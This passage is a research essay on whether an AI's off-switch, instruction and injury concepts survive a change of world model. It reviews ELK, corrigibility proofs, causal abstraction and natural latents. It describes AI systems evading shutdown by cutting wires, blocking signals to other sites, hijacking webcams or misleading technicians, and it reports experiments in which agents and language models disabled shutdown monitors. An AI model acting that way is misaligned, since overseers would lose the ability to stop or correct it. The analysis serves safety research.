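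Suppose AIXI's builders want diamonds. They can't locate diamonds inside its black-box programs, so they reward it for pictures of diamonds on its webcam. AIXI could fully meet this well-defined goal without producing any diamonds, by building a second machine that takes over the webcam and constantly shows it such pictures.

A better world model makes this more likely. Suppose AIXI could get the picture by making a real diamond, which works with probability 0.6 because the furnace is unreliable, or by taking over the webcam, which works with probability 0.5 because AIXI understands the camera poorly. It makes the diamond. Later it learns enough about the camera's electronics to raise the second probability to 0.95, and it takes over the webcam instead. The goal's definition never changed, so a check for ontological crises would find nothing, but the better model has led the agent away from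 what its builders wanted.

### One off-switch at three depths

A goal can refer to events in the world, not only to sensor readings. Suppose a warehouse robot must halt if "the off-switch has been pressed" and otherwise earns value for every crate it moves, so it does best on days when the rule never applies. The quoted phrase could mean that a register in the robot's controller holds a 1, that the red button has physically gone down, or that a person entitled to stop the robot has decided to stop it.

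If the rule refers to the register, no discovery about physics or people can make it unclear. Philosophers dispute whether any observation is free of theory, but a bit that arrives as an input is about as close to that as an observation can get. The builders would have to look for a new referent only if the hardware changed. But the robot can easily get round this rule by cutting the wire from the button or writing a 0 over the 1. It would then comply even while the technician was pressing the button. A corroded contact would have the same effect without any intent by the robot.

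If the rule refers to the press, the robot can't evade it by cutting the wire, because the button still goes down. But with the wire cut, the robot has to recognize the press from other evidence, such as a camera image, a click or the technician's annoyance, so its world model must contain buttons and presses. The robot that replaced its list of objects with a map of occupied floor might represent neither. A robot could also prevent the press itself by locking the control room or parking a pallet in front of the panel.

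A rule about the person's decision also covers the locked room, since a technician shouting through the door has plainly decided to stop the robot, and it ignores the cat that walks across the panel. But the robot's model then has to represent people, their decisions and who is entitled to decide, and these concepts could change if the model divided the world into agents differently. The robot can still get around the rule by influencing the technician herself, either by hiding damage that would have made her stop it or by persuading her that the noise is normal.

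| What "pressed" refers to | What a new world model could do to it | What tampering could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 in the register | Nothing, as long as the hardware stays the same | Cut the wire, overwrite the register, block the button, mislead the technician |
| The button going down | Leave out buttons or presses | Block the button, mislead the technician |
| An entitled person's decision | Leave out decisions or entitlement, or draw the boundaries of agents differently | Mislead the technician |

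The last column gets shorter because anything that keeps the technician from deciding also keeps her from pressing the button, and anything that keeps the button up keeps the register at 0. Tampering that defeats a rule about the decision therefore also defeats the rules about the button and the register, but the reverse isn't true. The middle column gets worse because a remote event leaves many traces, which the robot has to combine using its world model. The event is hard to fake because it leaves so many traces, but having to combine them makes the rule vulnerable to changes in the model.

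The value of anchoring a concept to the event, and not only to the signal, depends on what the system can influence. A chat assistant that produces only text may be unable to alter its own wiring but able to influence its user a great deal. Its main form of tampering is misleading the user, and even a rule about her decision doesn't prevent that. An anchor in the signal is good enough when nothing is trying to get around it. A table saw's switch, for example, works entirely at the level of the circuit, which is fine because the saw makes no plans.

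Builders could also combine the three and tell the robot to halt if any of them occurs. The robot then gains nothing by cutting the wire, since the press still counts. But if a new world model drops buttons and decisions, only the clause about the register still applies, and the robot can again avoid halting by cutting the wire. The combination protects against a change of world model or against tampering, but not against a change of world model followed by tampering, which is the order to expect in a system that is becoming more capable. It is still better than any one clause alone, though cats will cause a few unnecessary stops.

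Instructions follow the same pattern. When a user tells her assistant to leave the accounts folder alone, the rule could refer to the text the assistant received, the words she spoke, or what she meant. The text stays the same in every world model, but an assistant that shortens its own record could drop the sentence. The spoken words exist whether or not they are recorded, but the assistant must be able to represent a speaker, and it could end the call before she finishes. What she meant is the hardest to evade, but it depends on a model of her intentions, and the assistant could still change her intentions with a leading question, such as whether she really needs all those old files.

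For injury, a care robot's rule could refer to a fracture on an X-ray, a broken bone, or harm to the patient. The robot can satisfy a rule about X-rays by never sending a patient for one. A rule about broken bones closes that loophole and requires only that the robot's new world model still represent bodies, which a robot that lifts people almost certainly needs to do. A rule about harm covers more, such as keeping a healthy patient locked indoors, but it again raises the question of what baseline to measure harm against.

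A broken bone is one of the harms the builders want to prevent, but a button press matters only as a sign that somebody wants the machine to stop, and a sentence matters only for what the speaker meant by it. A rule against injury can therefore be defined by a physical event, while a rule about off-switches or instructions has to refer to somebody's state of mind. So although injury has the weakest anchor of the three in sensor readings, it may be the safest concept once a capable system has a reason to tamper.

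### Whether the diamond is still in the vault

The rules about presses and broken bones assume that someone can find those events in the AI's world model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how hard that can be, even for a question as simple as whether a diamond is still in its place. In its example, a building called the SmartVault uses sensors and machinery to protect the diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences stop the robber, but others put a fake diamond on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture, and their videos look just as good.

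The predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. Eliciting this latent knowledge means training the AI to report it. Christiano and colleagues think builders should add more cameras, but they don't want to rely on adding sensors faster than an AI can find plans to fool them.

Their starting proposal adds a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The builders train it on easy cases where people know the answer, and hope it will also answer the hard ones correctly. This training could produce two very different reporters.

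The desired reporter is a direct translator. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in the robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports which of the person's three options matches its location. The other reporter, a human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted video would say. Both give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened, so they score the same in training. But after a theft that no viewer could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still in the vault.

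If anything, training favours the simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 videos, a perfect translator matches 9,980 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 10,000.

Christiano and colleagues then try to penalize the simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity favours the translator only while translating is simpler than modelling the whole of human reasoning. The translation is short if the predictor represents rigid bodies, but if it represents molecules, atoms or fields, each level adds another step, and eventually simulating a person is the simpler program. This remedy therefore works best when the AI's world model resembles ours and gets weaker as the two diverge.

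"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also tries penalizing the reporter for using information that the predictor computes late, since a reporter that simulates human beliefs has to wait for the finished video. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if no one can find out. Once the robber tampers with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it is still uncertain whether it will be stolen. The reporter can therefore avoid the penalty by reporting that belief.

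The case closest to a change of world model is when people give up their own model and adopt the best one that training can find. They could then understand what the AI understands. But the best model may have no variable for diamonds, in which case people could label only the observations, as at the start of the webcam example. Christiano and colleagues think a clean replacement, such as an AI that describes everything as vibrating strings, is a useful picture but unlikely. They worry more about messy differences, where the AI's model is built from things a person wouldn't recognize as concepts. They were unsure whether the mismatch between models made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

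They ask only for "narrow" elicitation, meaning correct answers to questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer is unambiguous. They suspect this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If an AI can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, those people can decide later what they value. This helps the case for simple concepts, because full human values would not have to survive the translation intact.

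They also suggest asking for the causal history behind a reading. Imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person who asks it whether this is the same chair she sat on a minute ago. The AI needs to work out whether the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it or because somebody swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, and it can do this without settling what makes a chair the same chair. The same question applies to an off-switch, whose register may hold a 0 because nobody pressed the button or because the robot cut the wire. Even the technician's decision can have an ordinary history or an abnormal one. One possibility they list is that tiny computers control some of a person's neurons while she appears to behave as usual.

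This avoids some of the puzzles about persistence, since a rule against interfering with the usual history doesn't need an exact definition of "the same system". But the AI still has to translate its model into terms that people understand, so that it can say which of the two histories the model contains.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to its original ELK report, looks for anomalies in how the model arrives at its prediction. The mechanism behind "the diamond stays" would differ from the one behind "the camera will show a diamond that is gone", even when the videos match. Such a detector might not need a complete translation between the two world models. But it would need to tell suspicious anomalies from harmless ones, and a system that has just changed its world model will produce many unfamiliar mechanisms.

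*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues) tests experimentally whether researchers can read knowledge from a language model's internals when the model doesn't state it. This is progress on concealment, since the researchers know the hidden answers and can check the method against them. It is weaker evidence about changes in a world model, because people can already express the hidden answers.

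The clearest theoretical result is a proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) that feedback on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. In the paper's example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned either to recognize correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two give different answers only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data is assumed to contain none. If the engineer also makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that does perfectly in training has learned to predict the verdict.

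Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers training that scores agents only on their behavior and doesn't favor any among equally capable ones, so it leaves open methods that examine an agent's internals. It shows that such training *may* produce the wrong agent, but gives no probability. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables. They set aside mismatched world models, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Their proof therefore shows that the problem is hard even without a change of world model.

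### Guarantees that start from a given switch

Two recent papers prove that an agent with the right kind of goal will accept shutdown or correction, but both take as given which events count as a shutdown or an update.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper from January 2026, analyses a game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. If it waits, the person replies "on" or "off". Nayebi first proves that no single reward signal is enough if the assistant can rewire its own reward to a permanently high value, which is a formal analogue of taking over the webcam. He then gives the assistant five separate terms to maximize. From most to least heavily weighted, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

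The weights are far enough apart that the lower terms together can't outweigh the first. Suppose the weights are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 0.001, and the task is worth between −100 and 100. Acting without approval changes the first term from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 20. The assistant could gain at most 5 + 6 + 1 + 0.2 = 12.2 on the other four, so it waits. Nayebi also proves that if the assistant learns these terms with a small error, the probability of a safety failure stays below a constant times that error.

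In this game, "off" is a symbol that the person sends, and the shutdown states are a set that the designer has listed. The switch counts as working in a given state if waiting and then receiving "off" would lead into that set. The term that protects it is

−| E₀ − E₁ |

where E₀ is the probability that the switch works if the assistant does nothing, and E₁ is the probability that it works after the assistant's move. Breaking a working switch gives −| 1 − 0 | = −1. Now suppose that the assistant adopts a world model in which no state matches the designer's list. Both probabilities are 0 for every move, and so is the penalty. Breaking the switch scores as well as leaving it alone, which is the silent failure of a prohibition that no longer matches anything.

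Nayebi's error bound doesn't help the assistant, because losing a whole term is a large error. With the weights above, the bound on the probability of failure exceeds 30, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. His test for truthfulness similarly depends on a fixed list of predicates about the state of the world.

The term for waiting would survive because it rewards an action the assistant itself takes, and the reply arrives as an input, so neither depends on the assistant's world model. The assistant would still ask for approval and obey the answer. But the terms that gave it a reason not to interfere with whoever sends the answer might no longer work, so the guarantee would cover only the signal, like the register in the warehouse robot's controller. This doesn't contradict Nayebi's theorems, which don't claim to cover a change in the set of states.

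Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead tries to remove the agent's reason for tampering. In its example, an agent has to reach a target in a small grid. On the way it crosses a tile that may send a shutdown request, but it can first make a detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose that going straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 10 to the agent, taking the detour is worth 9, and going straight there while accepting requests is worth 3, because it will probably be shut down. The agent will refuse requests if it is allowed to. If its builders forbid refusal, its best remaining option is the detour, so it prevents the requests it would have to obey.

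Hudson's transformation scores each route as if the agent were going to refuse, so the straight route gets 10 and the detour 9 regardless of how the agent responds to requests. It then adds a small bonus, say 1, for accepting, so going straight there and accepting scores highest, at 11. The agent also considers only the score for its current action, so it has no future goal to protect. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance as long as no one sends an update.

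Hudson's experiments include a clear case of signal tampering. Hudson trained 64 agents with each method on a grid where the tile requested shutdown 90% of the time. Agents that could not refuse requests disabled the tile in 62% of tests in one version of the grid and 80% in another. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of tests, about as often as a request came, while no other method reached 10%. Hudson also gave three large language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected plans to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, though they still tried to cheat about as often.

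This is the best available argument for anchoring a safety concept in its signal. An agent with no reason to suppress a signal doesn't need a rule that covers the event behind it. But Hudson's definition covers only updates that arrive through "designated channels", which a function on world states picks out in advance. Hudson leaves it to developers, regulators or oversight bodies to decide who may use those channels. The definition also requires that blocking a channel leave the agent at least slightly worse off, but Hudson concedes that an agent could still block one by accident.

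The goal deliberately protects only the designated channels. The grid contains a second, undesignated shutdown tile, and the agent is meant to disable it, just as one would want an agent to ignore a stranger's commands. If a new world model led the agent to classify the real channel as undesignated, the same goal would give it a reason to block its own builders. Hudson's experiments don't test for this, because the two tiles stayed the same from training to testing, and the prompt described the monitor in ordinary English, a vocabulary the language models already shared with the people who wrote it.

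## When a simple concept survives a more detailed model

In a detailed model that describes a factory as wires, currents and moving steel, it can still be true that pressing the button stops the robot. Researchers have developed formal tests for when a simple description stays true inside a detailed one. The tests assume causes or probabilities, so they don't resolve philosophers' doubts about causation, but anyone who has both models can apply them.

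Causal abstraction is a family of tests that compare what two models predict when somebody intervenes. The theory of natural latents compares the hidden variables that two models use to explain the same observations. The papers that introduce these approaches use examples such as gases, elections and scientific theories, not off-switches. Applied to an off-switch, both approaches give more reason to expect the concept of pressing the button to survive a more detailed model than the concept of the stop it is supposed to cause.

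### Two routes to the same answer

An engineer can predict what heating does to a litre of gas in two ways. She could model all of its roughly 10²² molecules, work out how heating changes their motion, and then summarize the result as a temperature and a pressure. Or she could apply the heating in a simpler model that contains only temperature and pressure. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) accept the simpler model as a causal model of the gas if the two methods always give the same answer.

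Their models consist of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others and some random outside influences. An intervention replaces an equation with a fixed value. Removing a light bulb, for example, sets "the bulb is lit" to "no" whatever the wall switch does. Two maps connect the detailed model to the coarse one. The map τ summarizes each detailed state as a coarse state, and the map ω translates each detailed intervention into a coarse one. Let P(i) be the probabilities of the detailed states after intervention i, and Q(j) the probabilities of the coarse states after intervention j. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if

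τ(P(i)) = Q(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i

On the left, the engineer intervenes and then simplifies, while on the right she does the same steps in reverse order. Rubenstein and colleagues also require every coarse intervention to match at least one detailed one, so that the coarse model includes only actions that someone could carry out. And if someone can remove one bulb and then another without putting the first one back, the coarse model has to allow the same sequence.

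*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a vote on a proposition. The detailed model tracks 99 voters, and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model keeps only the three group totals and the winner. Running an advertisement in the detailed model and then adding up the votes gives the same probabilities as running it in the coarse model. This holds only for interventions on the advertisements, because the coarse model has no intervention that corresponds to making one particular voter vote yes.

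Grouping works when the parts of a group act alike. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in linear models, averages can replace the individual variables if each input has the same total effect on the outputs. For example, a model that predicts a company's electricity bill can replace "which sites are running" with "how many sites are running" if every site draws the same power.

### A button connected to nothing

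Beckers and Halpern think this test is too easy to pass. It checks only the allowed interventions, so the coarse model can be wrong about everything else. In their most extreme example, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other, because neither allows any intervention and each gives a single outcome probability 1.

Another of their examples uses two models with the same two variables, which can stand for a button and a robot's motors. In one model the motors follow the button, and in the other neither affects the other. Suppose the allowed interventions in the first model set only the button, while those in the second set the button and the motors together to matching values, as when a technician who presses the button also pulls the plug. After any allowed intervention, the two models give the same result, so each counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though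 the button works as an off-switch only in the first.

Beckers and Halpern close this gap with a definition called τ-abstraction, in which ω can't be chosen freely because the summary τ determines which coarse intervention each detailed one corresponds to. In the button example, τ leaves both variables as they are, so "set the button" can't correspond to "set the button and the motors". They also require τ to reach every state of the coarse model, so the coarse model can't contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks.

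*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) similarly criticizes the older test, giving a case in which a coarse model passes although it has lost a causal link. The fewer interventions the test covers, the weaker the connection it establishes between the two models. This matters for off-switches because people rarely press them. If an AI's new world model agrees with its old one on a thousand days when nobody touched the button, that is no evidence that the new model still contains a working off-switch.

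Beckers and Halpern define two stricter kinds of abstraction. A *strong* abstraction must account for every possible intervention on the coarse variables. A *constructive* abstraction must also build each coarse variable from its own separate group of detailed variables. They conjectured that the two are equivalent apart from a few technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions without such separate groups.

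Separate groups matter because overlapping concepts can't vary freely. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels and a coarse model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are black too. Because setting one count can restrict the other, the model is not a strong abstraction. Replacing the two counts with a single total fixes that but loses the distinction between the upper half and the left.

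Much of what people value overlaps like this. An elderly father's safety and independence both depend on who holds the keys to his house, and his family can rarely change one without affecting the other. A single score for his well-being would be easier to model but would hide the conflict between them. Whether a button is down overlaps little with anything else. This is a small point in favour of modest concepts, and it doesn't depend on sensors.

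### One AI at three sites

Suppose the old model of an AI system contains a single law, that the system turns off if somebody presses the button. In a better model, the AI runs at three sites. Pressing the button always stops site one, where the button is. It stops each of the other two independently with probability 0.9, because the signal sometimes fails to arrive. The word "off" now has three possible meanings.

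| What "off" could mean | Probability after a press |
|---|---|
| Site one has stopped | 1 |
| Most of the sites have stopped | 0.99 |
| All the sites have stopped | 0.81 |

The "most" reading fails only if both of the other sites keep running, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The "all" reading requires both to stop, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the old model, the two readings described the same event, so the person who wrote the rule "the system must go off when somebody presses the button" never chose between them.

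Each meaning is a different summary τ, so the test can compare them. The old model gives probability 1 that the system is off after a press. Pressing the button in the detailed model and then summarizing gives 1, 0.99 or 0.81, depending on the meaning. Only "site one has stopped" matches exactly. A system that rebinds its goal to best preserve its old predictions would therefore choose that meaning, which leaves two of the three sites outside the rule. De Blanc's method is likely to favor the same meaning. The builders almost certainly wanted all three sites to stop.

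The system could instead keep the meaning "all the sites have stopped" and change the law, so that a press turns the system off with probability 0.81. This new coarse model also passes the test. The concept can therefore survive with the old law and a weaker meaning of "off", or with the stronger meaning and a less reliable law. We can use the formal condition to check both versions but not to choose between them, and Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations.

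Relaxing the test doesn't settle the choice either. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest requiring only approximate agreement, since a slightly inaccurate model with few variables can be more useful than an accurate one with many. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) takes up this idea. If the test allowed a 1% error, "most of the sites have stopped" would pass too, and the builders still wouldn't get the meaning they wanted.

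The test can also give a different result as a system becomes more capable. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their transformations are exact only for the interventions they list, not for larger sets. An AI that learns to move its work from site one to site two can do something the old model doesn't include. A coarse model of the switch could therefore pass the test at first and fail it later, even if the wiring stayed the same.

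### A press that covers two actions

"Press" can come apart in the same way as "off". Suppose people at the company also say that somebody "pressed the switch" when she threw the main breaker, which always stops all three sites. If a fraction q of presses are really uses of the breaker, the probability that everything stops is

0.81 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 0.81 + 0.19q

The chance that everything stops is 0.81 if everyone uses the button, 0.905 if half of them use the breaker, and 1 if all of them do. The old model contains only "press", so no single figure is correct for it unless the mix is fixed, and the mix depends on people's habits. If the engineers always use the breaker in safety drills, every drill will succeed, but if someone presses the red button in an emergency, the chance that everything stops is 0.81.

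Philosophers call this multiple realizability, where several detailed states can bring about the same coarse one. Pärnpuu treats it as a separate difficulty from simpler cases, in which each old term reduces to something definite in the new model.

In a well-known case from medicine, researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol affected the risk of heart disease. When they put patients on diets that changed it, they found in some trials that more cholesterol raised the risk and in others that it lowered it. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. One diet may raise the total by raising LDL and another by raising HDL.

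Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through the problem with invented numbers. Each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium when one is high and the other low. The table gives the probability of heart disease in two versions of their example.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk when the components matter | Risk when only the total matters |
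|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

When the components matter, setting a patient's total to medium gives a risk of either 0.8 or 0.1, depending on how the doctor does it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They think the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects, and that "can't tell" is also acceptable. A single number would be misleading, but a randomized trial would produce one, and nothing in its results would show that the number depended on the diet the researchers used. Similarly, if a company only ever tests its off-switch with the breaker, nothing in the results will show whether they depend on using the breaker.

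When only total cholesterol matters, setting it to medium gives a risk of 0.3 however the doctor does it. But another disease in the example is present in 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. The manipulation is still ambiguous for that disease, because the effect of a medium total depends on the diet. Dong (2022) concludes more generally, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, that an intervention is well defined only in relation to a particular effect.

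For the AI running at three sites, pressing the button has a clear meaning for site one, which stops whether somebody uses the button or the breaker. It is unclear whether the press applies to all three sites. Again, only the weakest meaning of "off" carries over without trouble.

Human values involve many more ambiguous manipulations. A family can make an elderly father safer by fitting a handrail or by locking his front door. Both might prevent the same number of falls, but they would affect how he feels about his life very differently. An AI that had kept only "make him safer" from its old world model would have no reason to prefer the handrail. So the modest concepts still have an advantage here, because a press covers two actions and "safer" may cover hundreds.

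### Concepts that leave the same trace in several places

Causal abstraction needs both the old and the new model, but someone who wants to protect a concept in advance doesn't yet have the new one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what must be true of a concept in the old model for it to be recoverable from any new model of a certain broad kind.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same things but explain them with different latent variables. Alice can stand for the old world model and Bob for the new one. For two observables X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

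Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so that Λ accounts for everything they have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that each observable is enough by itself to work out Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, anyone can estimate the temperature from a small portion and get nearly the same answer from any other portion. Once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one portion give no information about those in another, unless the two are close together.

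The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and each have a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

To prove the "if" part, suppose Alice can read her latent off X₁ with one rule and off X₂ with another, and the two rules always agree. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any particular value of Bob's latent, so the results of Alice's two rules are independent too. Two independent results can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone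 and, by the same argument, a function of X₂ alone.

This makes the intuition behind observable anchors more precise. Let X₁ be the voltage on the button's wire and X₂ a camera image of the control panel. Either one is enough to tell whether somebody has pressed the button, so "pressed" satisfies redundancy. Any later model that predicts both correctly, and has a latent that explains why they go together, must contain "pressed" in some form. If the robot cuts the wire, the voltage no longer shows whether somebody has pressed the button, so the guarantee no longer holds.

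"All the sites have stopped" does much worse with the same two observables. After a press its probability is 0.81, which leaves about 0.70 bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). Neither the wire nor the camera at site one reduces that uncertainty. The builders could make this stronger meaning recoverable by installing two independent monitoring systems that each read the status of all three sites. Anyone could then tell from either system whether all the sites had stopped. The builders would also have to stop the AI from interfering with the monitors.

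Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem includes an error bound. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same for another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. In another model that describes the coin only by its bias, the bias would therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first result.

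They also suggest treating many weak observations as two large ones, which usually gives a much better bound. A single roll of a loaded die reveals little about its bias, but the first 500 rolls and the second 500 give nearly the same estimate. This helps the case for human values as well as for simpler concepts. One phone call to his sister doesn't show that a man is lonely, but his phone calls and evenings in spring might show it about as well as those in autumn. "Lonely" would then be close to redundant even without a distinctive sensor reading. Not every value leaves enough traces for this, and some, like the wish to send a plaque out of the solar system, leave none.

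The assumption about predictions is the hardest to satisfy, since people usually adopt a new model because it predicts better than the old one. Alice and Bob only have to agree about X₁ and X₂, and the old and new models of the factory could well make the same predictions about the wire and the camera. But the models make different predictions about sites two and three, so the theorem doesn't cover any concept that Alice defined with her old predictions about those sites.

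The bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires the two agents to make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* constructs two sets of predictions that are close by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, but have very different natural latents. A commenter on the piece doubted that this counterexample is realistic for two agents who have simply learned from somewhat different data.

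Two world models can be almost identical on average and still disagree about the event that a safety rule is for. Suppose somebody presses an AI's off-switch on one day in a thousand. One model gives a probability of 0.99 that every site then stops, and the other gives 0.81. If the models agree about everything else, the divergence between them, averaged over all days, is less than a thousandth of a bit, whichever model is taken as the reference.

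*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* offers a partial remedy. It proves that if a latent is natural for a weighted mixture of several models' predictions, and stays natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model. Builders could use this result to look for concepts that hold up across every model they can think of, but it can't cover models nobody has thought of yet.

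Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents, which is hard. The theorem also does not ensure that the AI's goal refers to the concept.

### Three parts against thirty

Causal abstraction and natural latents deal with one concept at a time, but a goal usually contains several, and part of the case for modest goals is that they contain fewer. If a system rebinds each concept correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a goal with three concepts survives intact 86% of the time, and a goal with thirty survives intact 21% of the time.

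These figures depend on what counts as a part, and a goal's number of parts in the old model is a poor guide to its number in the new one. An off-switch goal had three parts in the old model: the button, the press and the halt. In the new model, "press" covers the button and the breaker, and "halt" covers three sites. If the system has to get each of these right separately, the goal has six parts instead of three, and its chance of success falls from 86% to 74%. Human values would presumably split as well, so the off-switch goal would probably still be more likely to survive than they would.

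The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Friendship, fairness and loneliness all presuppose people who last through time, and so does an instruction, so a new model that describes people in an unfamiliar way may break all of them together. Suppose the system has a 0.04 probability of losing something that every part presupposes, and that otherwise the parts fail independently, at a rate that keeps each part's overall chance of success at 0.95. A goal with three parts then survives intact 93% of the time, and a goal with thirty parts 70% of the time. The gap is 23 percentage points, down from 65 when all failures were independent. If every failure came from a shared presupposition, both goals would survive 95% of the time.

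An off-switch goal needs all of its parts, because a system that correctly identifies the button and the press but not the halt gives no protection. If errors in the parts are independent, the goal has a 14% chance of failing this way. The goal with thirty parts rarely survives whole, but it has a 94% chance of keeping at least 27 of them. If losing a tenth of what people care about were only a tenth as bad as losing everything, the thirty-part goal would be safer.

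When Soares claims that human values are fragile, he is denying that this proportion holds. A calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose the world has thirty units of resources and thirty things that people value, with one unit spent on each. Let the total value be the thirty amounts multiplied together, so that it starts at 1 and falls to zero if anything gets nothing. Now suppose the system has lost one part of its goal, say friendship, and moves resources from friendship to the other 29 things in equal shares.

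| Share of friendship's resources that the system moves | Total value that remains |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0 |

A system that makes small changes does almost no harm, because people gain nearly as much elsewhere as they lose in friendship. But a system that optimizes as hard as it can moves everything away from friendship, which has no weight in its goal, and destroys all the value.

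The result also depends on multiplying the amounts. If each thing is worth the square root of what it receives and the values are added, moving all of friendship's resources to the other things reduces the total by only 1.7%. Human values are probably somewhere between these two cases. People can do without opera if they have enough of other things, but extra food and music don't make up for having no freedom.

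Strong optimization can also exploit a gap in a simple concept. Suppose the system now takes "off" to mean "site one has stopped". If it has no particular reason to keep running, the gap does limited harm, and pressing the off-switch still stops all three sites 81% of the time. But if it does better by continuing to work, it can move the work to sites two and three and block the signal to them. Pressing the switch then stops site one, which satisfies the rule, while the work continues at the other two. A system needs some other reason to get around an off-switch rule, whereas a system told to maximize human values would take resources away from friendship just by pursuing its goal.

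## What happened to human concepts when science changed

People have replaced their own world models many times, and historians can say what happened to the old concepts. Philosophers have argued for decades about which concepts should survive such a change. Their debate began with the claim behind observable anchors, that what people observe stays the same when theories change.

### Whether observations outlast theories

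Many philosophers of science in the first half of the twentieth century divided scientific vocabulary into observational words like "red", "hot" and "floats", which describe things an observer can check on the spot, and theoretical words like "electron". On this view, a new theory introduces new theoretical words but leaves the observational ones unchanged. Ernest Nagel held in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that an experimental law has a meaning independent of the theory that first explained it, so the law can survive when that theory is abandoned.

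Norwood Russell Hanson had already objected in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believes that the earth stands still, sees the sun climb, while Kepler, who believes that the earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. Hanson called observation "theory-laden".

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a theory also affects what people choose to measure. When followers of Aristotle watched a stone swing on a string, they saw a heavy body falling with difficulty to its resting place, so they were interested in how long it took to stop. Galileo saw a motion that almost repeats itself, and he timed the swings. Similarly, a robot with a new world model would still receive the voltage from its off-switch, but it might check the wire too rarely to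 notice a press.

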